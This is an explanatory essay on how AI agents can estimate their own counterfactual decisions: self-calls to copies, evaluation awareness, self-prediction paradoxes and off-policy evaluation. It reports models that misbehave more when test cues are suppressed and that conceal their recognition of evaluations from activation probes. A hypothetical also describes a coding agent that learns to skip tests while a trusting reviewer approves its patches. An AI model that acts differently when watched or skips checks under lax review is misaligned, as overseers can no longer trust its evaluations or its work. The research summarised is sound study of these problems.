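So far the agent has known which fact to remove. It might instead want to know how much a fact would have to change to alter its decision. For example, a coding agent could ask how many files a patch would have to touch before the agent would run the full test suite.

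Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this ability in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, the model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It then has to change the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction. The change is valid if the model makes the opposite prediction when it sees the new description in a fresh context. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible descriptions. The researchers obtained the model's prediction for every one, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

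When the models could change the description as much as they liked, 97% of their changes were valid on average. This fell to 36% when they had to make the smallest change that would work, and that rate varied widely from model to model.

The high figure is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In a similar task about house prices, o3 often flipped a prediction from cheap to expensive by choosing the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms. Any model would classify that house as expensive. Finding a small change that works requires a model to predict where its own answer switches, and the models usually proposed changes too small to switch it. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any of the three tasks.

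Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. They rechecked failed changes for Llama 3.3 70B using 50 rewordings of the prediction task, and 91.4% still failed under every rewording, so an unstable boundary wasn't the reason. The reasoning models identified the closest of four alternatives 98 to 100% of the time, so at least those models could judge which change was smallest. In the 30 traces that the researchers read from one reasoning model, the model never tried to predict its own behaviour and reasoned as though some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict itself step by step raised its share of valid changes only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

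An agent that can call copies of itself doesn't need this self-knowledge. In the house-price task, floor area takes 20 values, from 500 to 10,000 square feet. If the model's predictions only switch from cheap to expensive as the area grows, the agent can find the switching point in at most five calls by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. This gives the smallest change that flips the prediction when only area varies; a search over several features would need more calls.

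The calls have to go to a fresh context, because earlier messages can determine the answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models to revise inputs so that their answers would change to a given target. They then tested each revision twice, with and without the earlier conversation in context. On school mathematics problems, the difference was enormous:

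| Model | Reaches the target in a fresh context | Reaches the target with the conversation in context |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |

In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about the weight of a parcel so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and in a fresh context the model answered 26. A model that can still see the conversation can repeat the target number without solving the problem. The researchers also asked for only the answer, without working, which probably made it harder to get the arithmetic right.

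The earlier conversation didn't always help a model agree with itself. On yes-or-no decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B reached the target 90% of the time in a fresh context and 77% of the time with the conversation present. An agent therefore can't correct for the conversation's effect by subtracting a fixed amount from the in-context result.

More recent models explain themselves well enough to give an observer some help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, whose findings appear in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how 18 others would answer about 7,000 altered questions, with and without the other model's explanation of its original answer. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

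gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or a quarter of the possible improvement. The largest measured gain was about a third. But some explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it wouldn't take active measures that cause harm, but it chose such a measure when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Someone who relied on the explanation would have expected the same decision after the swap, while a single call with the genders swapped would have shown the different one.

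### Facts that a copy can't forget

An agent can withhold information from a copy of itself only if that information is in the context. Facts the model learned in training are in its weights, so every copy has them too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can set such knowledge aside. They asked nine models to forecast the outcomes of real events using only information available before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models probably knew the outcomes. Others had happened afterwards. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. It worked best for business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, closing 33%.

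The known events might just have been easier to forecast. To check, Li and colleagues took questions from late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. They scored forecasts by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek did slightly worse on events that neither could have known about. This compares only two models, but it suggests that leaked knowledge accounts for much of the gap.

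Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak. About 98% of the reasoning traces did not mention anything from after the cut-off date, and the models with the most training in reasoning had the fewest such mentions and the largest gaps.

Instructions to imagine lower ability fail in a similar way. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that fifth-grade pupils answered 69% of a set of reading questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 97% when told to act like one of them. An agent that wants to know how it would do with less knowledge or ability needs a version with different weights, such as one whose training ended earlier, because prompting a copy of itself to act ignorant doesn't change the copy's weights.

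### When a copy's answer is good evidence

A copy's reply is direct evidence about a version of the agent only if the copy has the same weights and settings as that version. For instance, a copy that must answer in one word is a poor guide to an agent that reasons at length before it decides. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 usually made little difference to whether revisions reached their targets, but on two datasets it mattered a good deal for the Llama models. A copy with the same settings also has the self-call tool, so it might call further copies.

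The copy also needs everything the agent knew except the one fact. For a coding agent, this means the bug report, the files and the output of its commands so far. The agent has to remove the user's complaint and every later message and file change that depended on it. If the agent has already written "the user is right about the loop" and edited the loop, it has to remove both the message and the edit. The copy then has to do that part of the work again.

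The agent also has to call the copy several times. If the blinded version would approve an application 60% of the time, a single reply will be a refusal 40% of the time. A majority of five replies will be approvals 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be approvals 85% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove the variation. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities still differed substantially from call to call, and they averaged each measurement over 50 calls.

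Removing a fact can leave clues to it behind. The pronouns in the models' own calls are an obvious example, but subtler differences are common. Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from an existing dataset in which another model had written a separate text for each combination of race, gender and age. When they deleted the words for race from the original texts, the versions that should then have been identical still differed in 91% of the groups. For example, one text about a military recruit described a Black woman as a "young woman, while young", and the version for a white woman just used "young person". A copy reading these texts with the race removed would still be judging different descriptions, so the researchers rewrote every scenario from a single template.

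An agent can check its redactions for clues by redacting two versions of a case that differ only in the fact in question, then asking a copy to guess the fact from each. If the guesses differ systematically, the redacted text still reveals the fact. Even if the guesses are identical, the copy may not be neutral. For example, it may assume that a nurse of unstated gender is a woman. The blinded answer is what the model would decide without the information, which is not necessarily what it should decide.

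### Signs that the case is a test

A copy may also behave differently if its prompt looks like a test. Self-call prompts often do, because they tend to be short, self-contained cases that end with a question and show no sign of a real user.

To test whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, researchers have strengthened or weakened that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these experiments. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added remarks about being evaluated to models' reasoning or removed them, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activations to make them more or less aware of tests. This also changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied by model.

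Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more. Suppressing those features may have changed more than the model's recognition of tests, so the increase in misbehaviour may have other causes too.

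Other experiments found weaker effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families encode the difference between evaluation and ordinary use, but only a strong intervention across several layers changed their behavior. Signs of a test can therefore distort a copy's answer, but nobody can predict by how much.

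The copy's own text doesn't reliably show whether it noticed that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Examining the copy's activations doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations with three families of methods, and none consistently did better than chance.

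A line of framing can greatly change how the same model responds. It added the symbol to 5% of its replies to one set of harmful requests, but to 94% when the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. On ordinary user conversations, that statement raised the rate from 15% to 62%. An agent that begins its call with "This is a test of how you would respond" could have a similar effect on its copy.

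*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even small mismatches with real use can make a model aware that it is being evaluated. In its tests on GPT-5.2, simulated deployments produced rates of awareness much closer to those in real use than traditional evaluations did. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. A self-call should therefore reuse the agent's actual conversation wherever possible, with only the fact in question removed, instead of summarising the case as a puzzle.

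Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant, then sends a copy the same case without the applicant's race, and the copy accepts. The missing information may be the reason, but the copy may also have been more careful because the prompt looked like a test of fairness. To check, the agent can make a second call that includes the applicant's race. If that copy also accepts, race can't explain the difference, and something about the call itself must. Comparing the two copies over repeated samples cancels any effect that the form of the call has on both, but a prompt that states an applicant's race may look more like a test of fairness than one that omits it.

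## Why an agent cannot fully simulate its own decision

If a simulated copy of an agent lacks one fact that the agent has, the copy faces a different decision. A coding agent might instead want to predict its present decision, such as whether it will run the test suite on the current patch, and use the prediction in deciding. If it tries to make this prediction by simulating itself exactly, it never finishes.

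### The regress

The argument has three premises:

1. Before it decides, the agent simulates its own decision, and it uses the result.
2. The simulation is exact, so it carries out every step of the real decision.
3. The agent has a finite budget of steps.

The real decision includes a step that simulates the decision (the first premise), and the simulation has to include that step too (the second premise). The simulation therefore contains another simulation, which contains a third, and so on. Suppose the agent has 10,000 tokens and needs 1,000 of them to read the patch and act on the result. It then has 9,000 tokens left to reproduce a 10,000-token process. In general, if the decision takes N steps and the agent spends k of them on anything besides simulation, then N must be at least N + k, which is impossible for any finite N if k is 1 or more.

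Moving the simulation to another machine doesn't help, because the agent then waits for its copy while the copy waits for a copy of its own. Two different agents get into the same loop if each runs the other's code to find out what it will do, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out. The paper also notes that a program can have access to its own source code, by a standard theorem of computability theory. An agent can therefore know its own code completely, but it can't finish running that code if one of the steps is to run the same code to the end.

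The second premise is the easiest to give up, because prediction doesn't always require simulation. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of astronomers who predict a gas planet's orbit without following its molecules. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recalls that for years he studied the menu at the same Santa Fe restaurant, felt that he might order anything, and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would. Krumm and Müller conjecture that such shortcuts are the exception, and that a general-purpose computer can reproduce the output of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They have not proved this or settled on an exact formulation. The regress therefore rules out an exact simulation inside the decision, but an agent may still be able to guess well what it will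 decide.

### Three ways to stop it

Limiting the depth of simulation ensures that the agent finishes, but it can then simulate only a shallower version of itself. Let A₀ decide without simulating anything, A₁ simulate A₀ before deciding, A₂ simulate A₁, and so on. A₃, for example, forecasts what A₂ will do. That forecast is also correct for A₃ if the extra level doesn't change the decision, as when both versions run the test suite on every patch. But suppose each version does the opposite of the version it simulates. If A₀ runs the suite, A₁ skips it and A₂ runs it, so each simulation gives the wrong forecast for the version running it.

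The agent could also simulate a simpler version of itself. If it nearly always runs the test suite when a patch touches more than five files, it can predict its decision by counting files. The prediction fails when full deliberation would have led to a different decision, and those are the cases that justify deliberating.

A third option is to call a copy that doesn't have the self-call tool. If the agent wants to know how it would have judged the patch without reading the complaint, and it would have judged it without calling a copy, this copy is the right one to ask. But if the agent uses the copy's reply to predict its own final decision, the prediction leaves out the step in which the agent reads the reply and decides. In Christian and Mazor's disputes, such a prediction would have been wrong about GPT-4.1 in roughly a fifth of cases.

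### An agent that defies its own forecast

Suppose the coding agent predicts whether it will run the suite, then does the opposite. Either prediction will be wrong, and a larger budget would not help. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) concludes more generally that no program can always predict its own behaviour, because it could use the prediction to act against it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the situation to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

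Lloyd uses a contrary agent to show that shortcuts can't always exist. The argument starts with a numbered list of all the deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit T. If some method could predict any of their answers, also within T, one could build a decider G that takes a number k, uses the method to predict decider k's answer to question k, and gives the opposite answer. Lloyd treats the time needed to reverse an answer as negligible, so G is itself on the list, at some number g. When G receives question g, it has to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so any general method of prediction must take longer than T for some decisions.

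Lloyd also states the conclusion without the word "some", claiming that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. This stronger version is false, because his wife can know his lunch order with less effort than he puts into choosing it.

The argument also does not rule out others predicting the agent. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an outside predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent, provided she does not reveal her prediction. Anyone who reads the contrary agent's forecast can easily predict its action by reversing that forecast.

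A forecast that stays in a coding agent's context can change what the agent does, even though nobody is likely to design an agent to defy its own forecasts. For example, an agent that writes "I will probably forget to run the tests" may then be less likely to forget.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose the agent writes down a probability p that it will run the suite, and then decides with that number in view. Let b(p) be the probability that it really does run the suite after writing p. The forecast is accurate only if

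p = b(p)

A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of b. Take an agent for which

b(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose an agent's forecast of how likely it is to run a test suite affects how often it runs it. If it forecasts a probability of 0, it runs the suite 60% of the time, and if it forecasts 1, it runs the suite 10% of the time. If the rate falls linearly between these points, a forecast of p leads to a rate of 0.6 − 0.5p. The forecast is accurate only when p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4, or 40%.

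The agent can also find this value by repeated correction. It starts with 0.6, learns that this forecast would lead to a rate of 0.3, tries 0.3, and continues through 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125. Each correction halves the distance to 0.4. A depth limit would produce the same sequence if each level forecast the rate of the level below. Correction doesn't always work. With b(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is 0.5, but an agent that starts at 0.6 alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. Finetuning a model on its own measured behaviour also changes that behaviour, so it is the same kind of correction and may not settle either.

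If b is continuous and takes every forecast between 0 and 1 to a rate between 0 and 1, it has a fixed point, which is a forecast p where b(p) = p. The difference b(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because b(0) can't be negative, and at most zero at p = 1, because b(1) can't exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive.

A deterministic yes-or-no response can lack a fixed point. If the agent runs the suite whenever its forecast p is below 0.5 and skips it otherwise, its rate is 1 for low forecasts and 0 for high ones, so it never equals the forecast. Other deterministic agents do have fixed points. One that always runs the suite has a fixed point at p = 1. One that does whatever it predicts has fixed points at both 0 and 1, so either forecast would come true. Accuracy then gives the agent no reason to prefer either forecast, and it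 might as well make the one that leads to the better result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an outside predictor who shares its predictions could exploit this, steering the agent by choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to announce.

Randomness can restore the missing fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues define a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than q?" It must answer correctly, except that it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and M would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and M would always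 output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half of the time.

Such an oracle exists mathematically, but nobody can run one directly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a program can approach the answers of one such oracle through successive corrections, though the program is not generally guaranteed to be able to determine how close it has come. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for idealised agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything else. It shows that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

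### The five-and-ten problem

To make a choice, an agent has to know more than what it will do. It also has to know what would happen if it did something else, and certainty about its own action gets in the way. The probability of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0, which has no value.

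Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse failure in agents that reason by proof. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Its world is a short program that pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent knows this program and its own code. It spends a set amount of time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y"

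where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10. But the statement P, "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", is true if the agent takes the $5. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so when the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

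The other ingredient is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The agent goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof.
2. P promises more for the $5 than for the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, which makes the first half of P true. The agent doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well. So P is true.
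4. The agent can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, because it knows both programs. It has then proved that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent proves is true, but it wrongly treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a claim about what taking the $10 would cause. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the $10. The result doesn't depend on unlimited resources, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

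A reader objects in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that this agent isn't maximising anything, because its code tells it to look for one particular kind of proof. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly, and they consider a fairer agent that accepts any proof about the two payoffs and takes whichever bill the proof shows is worth more. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if someone replaces the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the straightforward proof gets longer while the misleading ones stay about the same length, so the agent may find a misleading one first.

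Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent should mean by "if I did the other thing", even when everything about the world is known. They don't predict that machines will fail this way, and language models don't choose their actions by searching for formal proofs.

### Why random exploration only partly repairs this

Leaving the agent a little uncertain about its action avoids the 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero. But the agent can still make a bad decision. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to being sound and always going left, and 1% to being damaged and choosing at random. Given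 that it goes right, the probability of damage is 100%. It therefore expects disaster on the right path and keeps going left, even if the right path is safe.

A better remedy is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random and see what happens. An agent that sometimes picks up the $10 bill this way will learn that doing so gets it $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case with no bearing on its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of its next action should take a different one. Acting against its confident predictions in this way keeps the agent from becoming certain of them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the "chicken rule" as the corresponding fix for agents that reason by proof.

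Exploration still measures the wrong thing in some cases, because an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled disposition to steal, but couldn't foresee a theft that came from a random impulse, so such a theft may benefit the applicant.

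A coding agent could make the same mistake about its tests. Suppose the agent gains 2 units by skipping the test suite, and a human reviewer who trusts it approves its patches at a glance. If the agent skips the suite at random in 1% of submissions, the reviewer still trusts it, and it records a gain of 2 each time. It concludes that skipping is better and starts skipping every time. The reviewer notices and questions every patch, which loses the agent 5 units per submission and leaves it 3 worse off overall. The agent's exploration data were accurate, but they measured occasional skips under a policy of almost always running the tests.

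### Comparing two programs from outside

Fallenstein and colleagues write the world as a program with an empty slot for the agent's action, so they don't have to prove anything about the agent's own choice. In their example, the world pays $20 if the agent takes action 0 and $15 if it takes action 1. They put 0 and then 1 in the slot and compare the results. The same method solves the five-and-ten problem, since the world pays $5 with "5" in the slot and $10 with "10".

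Demski and Garrabrant object that most of the difficulty is in creating this slot. Someone posing the problem from outside can see which part is the agent, but an agent inside the world doesn't observe how the world depends on its choice. The coding agent's test-suite rule already has such a slot, however, because the rule is a setting that can be turned on or off. A separate program can run the tasks with the rule off (R₀) and with it on (R₁), then compare the scores.

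The regress then disappears because neither version runs the comparison, and neither can defy the forecast because neither sees it. Each version acts in its own runs, so there is no division by zero. A misleading proof cannot affect R₁'s score either, because the score comes from what happened when R₁ ran and not from an if-then statement whose "if" part is false.

This works only if the versions being compared don't run the comparison themselves. Suppose a third version, R₂, compares R₀ and R₁ afresh before every submission. R₂ can simulate both, but it can't add itself to the options and simulate all three exactly. A separate program can still test R₂.

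If the reviewer responds to the agent's policy, a trial has to last long enough for the reviewer to notice the change. Copies of the agent also complicate a trial. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent should regard itself as also controlling the choices of others that run the same code. A trial has to change as many copies as the decision will. Suppose fifty copies of the coding agent share one test server. If a trial turns the rule on for only one of them, the suite finishes quickly, but if all fifty adopt the rule because of that result, they may spend most of their time in a queue.

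Computability theory also limits what such comparisons between two versions can establish. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that no procedure can supply, for every pair of programs, a finite set of tests that is certain to expose any difference between them. This holds even if both programs always finish and only answer yes or no. The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

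No procedure can take any two programs that always finish and return a finite set of tests guaranteed to expose any difference between them, because it would solve the halting problem. For any program E, we can write one program that outputs "no" for every number, and a second that, given a number t, runs E for t steps and outputs "yes" if E has stopped by then and "no" otherwise. Both always finish, and they differ on some input exactly when E eventually stops. If the procedure existed, we could run the second program on each test it returned. A "yes" on any test would mean that E stops, and a "no" on all of them would mean that it never does.

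Two versions can therefore agree on 500 tasks and still differ on the next one, and no general method can determine which further tasks would settle whether they differ. This limit applies only to methods that must work for every pair of programs with infinitely many possible inputs. If two programs are known to differ, trying one input after another will eventually find a difference. Lu also stresses that the theory sets no upper limit on practical improvement. An agent that wants to know which version solves more bugs of a familiar kind needs a representative sample of those bugs, not a complete set of tests.

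## Estimating from past records how another version would have done

Comparing two versions from outside can take hundreds of new rollouts, but an agent in regular use already has records of thousands. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how another version would have done. It works when the two versions make nearly the same choices, but quickly becomes unreliable as their choices diverge.

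### Reweighting the record

The basic method is importance sampling. Let π_b be the policy that produced the records and π_e the policy of the version under evaluation. The other version would have produced some of the recorded runs often and others hardly ever, so importance sampling gives each run a weight:

w = [π_e(a₁ | h₁) / π_b(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T | h_T) / π_b(a_T | h_T)]

Here a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything the agent had seen by then. If R is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the estimated success rate is the average of w × R over all recorded runs.

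The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities whichever version acts, so those probabilities cancel and don't appear in the formula (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*). The formula also corrects for agents' tendency to test more on hard tasks, which made Chen and colleagues' raw comparison misleading. On those tasks π_b(test | h) is high, so each recorded test gets less weight.

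Suppose the recorded version runs a test with probability 0.2 at each of ten independent decisions, and the alternative does so with probability 0.8. Each test multiplies the weight by 4, and each skipped test divides it by 4. The average weight per decision is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1, so the estimate has no bias. But a run with ten tests has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The mean squared weight is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25 per decision and 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, for a whole run.

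A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of recorded runs by the mean squared weight to find how many new rollouts of the alternative would give an equally precise estimate. By this rule, the agent would need about 13 million recorded runs to match 100 new rollouts. At the 80 cents per rollout that Chen and colleagues paid, those runs would cost over $10 million.

With only 1,000 records, the estimate will usually be far too low. The alternative would run at least eight tests 68% of the time, but the recorded version does so in only about 1 run in 12,800, so the records probably contain no such run. If they do include a run with eight tests that solves the task, its weight of 4,096 is enough to put the estimated success rate above 400%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs (weighted importance sampling) keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it then depends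 almost entirely on that one run.

The problem comes mainly from the number of decisions. If the versions differed at only one decision, with the same probabilities, 325 records would be worth 100 new rollouts. A rule to run the test suite before submitting changes only one decision, so importance sampling could evaluate it, provided the recorded version sometimes ran the suite. If it never did, π_b is zero and the weight is undefined. The agent could prepare for such questions by running the suite before a random 10% of its submissions, which would give about 100 records with the suite per thousand submissions.

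### Why the weights get worse with text

A language model acts by writing text, so it has far more than two options at each step. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) points out that the recorded version gives almost no probability to most of the texts another version might write, and that a run may have 50 steps. Liu and colleagues found that the weights for agents in four text environments spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the weights with a learned forecast of the reward, produced values as large as 6 × 10²⁰ on a benchmark that scores answers between 0 and 1.

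Even the probability of a recorded action can be hard to calculate. In one household task, a model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. That command wasn't available, so the surrounding program executed "go to cabinet 1", which shared two words with it. The probability of the executed action is the total probability of every text that the program would have turned into it, and there are too many such texts to list.

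Importance sampling has a further problem when the agent runs at temperature 0, because the agent then in principle gives one action a probability of 1 and all the others 0. Liu and colleagues produced their records at temperature 0, so they had to substitute the model's ordinary token probabilities. Importance sampling was therefore unlikely to do well in their comparison, and they present it as a diagnostic reference, not a serious competitor.

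### Learning a model of the environment

An agent can avoid the weights by training a world model on the recorded runs to predict how the environment will respond to an action. The other version then acts inside the world model. The two versions may differ at every step, but the estimate is only as good as the predicted responses, and one wrong response can affect everything after it. For a coding agent, the world model would have to predict a test suite's output for an untested patch.

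Liu and colleagues built a small world model, with 7.4 million parameters, to simulate search-based question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. It compresses each observation into 64 numbers. To predict the next observation, it starts with random noise and denoises it in 50 steps, guided by the history and the latest action. An adapter converts the result into a form the language model can read, and the language model chooses its next action. This repeats until the world model predicts that the task has ended. The estimate is the average predicted reward over 32 or 64 of these simulated runs.

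The world model also steers each observation towards futures in which the evaluated agent's own actions would be likely. A real environment doesn't do this. For example, a shop's website responds to a click in the same way whoever clicks. The imagined responses therefore aren't simply estimates of the real ones, although removing the steering made the rankings less accurate.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues made five variants of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the predicted order of the variants with the true order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, averaged +0.82 over six configurations, compared with −0.61 for importance sampling and +0.48 for its weighted form.

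This order is easy to predict, because random actions usually make an agent worse. On the five configurations with a single agent, that rule alone has a rank correlation of about +0.93 with the true scores, while the world model averaged +0.82. Liu and colleagues had noticed the same problem in a rival method, whose formula lowered its estimates linearly as randomness increased. The method scored about +0.9 on every configuration even when its underlying estimates were wrong, so they changed the method. The sixth configuration is a better test because it mixes variants of two differently trained agents. The world model scored +0.81 on it.

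The predicted scores themselves were far too high, as two of the configurations show:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, true score | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Question answering, predicted | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.364 |
| Household tasks, true score | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Household tasks, predicted | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.778 |

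One reason may be that Liu and colleagues showed the world model successful runs five times as often as they occurred. These errors don't cancel when an agent compares the variants. On the household tasks, the true gap between the first and last variants is 25 points, but the predicted gap is 1.4. If a solved task is worth 40, the better variant is worth an extra 10, but the agent would estimate that extra value at 0.56 and refuse to pay even 1 for it.

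The ranking also varied by chance. For the household agent in the table, five repetitions gave rank correlations of −0.50, +0.90, +1.00, −0.30 and +0.80. The reported +0.80 came from averaging the predictions before computing the correlation. An agent also could not judge the estimates by how well the world model fitted held-out records, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between that fit and the accuracy of the estimates. The savings are limited too, since the language model still has to choose every action in the imagined runs.

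### What would have happened in this very run

These methods estimate averages. After a failed run, an agent may instead want to know whether that particular run would have succeeded if it had tested its patch. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, distinguish three kinds of question, which for a coding agent would be:

- Association: how often do runs with tests succeed?
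- Intervention: how often would runs succeed if the agent had to test?
- Counterfactual: this run failed without tests, so would it have succeeded with them?

Average success rates can't tell us how likely a particular failed run was to succeed under another version. Suppose 60% of runs succeed without tests and 70% succeed with them. If tests never cause a failure, they prevent 10 of every 40 failures, so a run that failed without tests had a 25% chance of succeeding with them. But the averages would be the same if tests prevented all 40 failures and caused 30 of the 60 successful runs to fail. In that case, every run that failed without tests would have succeeded with them. Collecting more runs of each kind can't distinguish between these cases, because each run is done either with tests or without them.

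The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers such questions in three steps. From what happened, infer the chance factors in the run. Change the one thing in question. Then work out the result with the same chance factors. In a language model, the chance factors are the random numbers that select each token. One way to select a token is the Gumbel-max rule:

next token = the token v with the largest log P(v) + U(v)

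P(v) is the model's probability for token v, and each U(v) is a random number drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution. Tokens selected this way follow the model's probabilities exactly. Anyone who stores the random numbers can later change the prompt, which changes P, and reuse the same U.

Suppose a model chooses "submit" with probability 0.8 and "test" with probability 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.3 for "submit" and 1.2 for "test". Adding each random number to the natural log of the option's probability gives totals of 0.08 and −0.41, so the model submits. With a prompt that makes the options equally likely, the same random numbers give −0.39 and 0.51, so in this run the model would have tested. The new prompt would switch 37.5% of the runs that originally submitted to testing.

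This answer depends on how the program uses random numbers to choose actions, a rule engineers can pick for convenience. Another program could draw one number between 0 and 1 and run tests if the number is below 0.2 under the first prompt, or above 0.5 under the second. It would test as often as the original program under each prompt, but every run that tested under the first prompt would submit under the second. The model's probabilities alone therefore don't determine what would have happened in a particular run.

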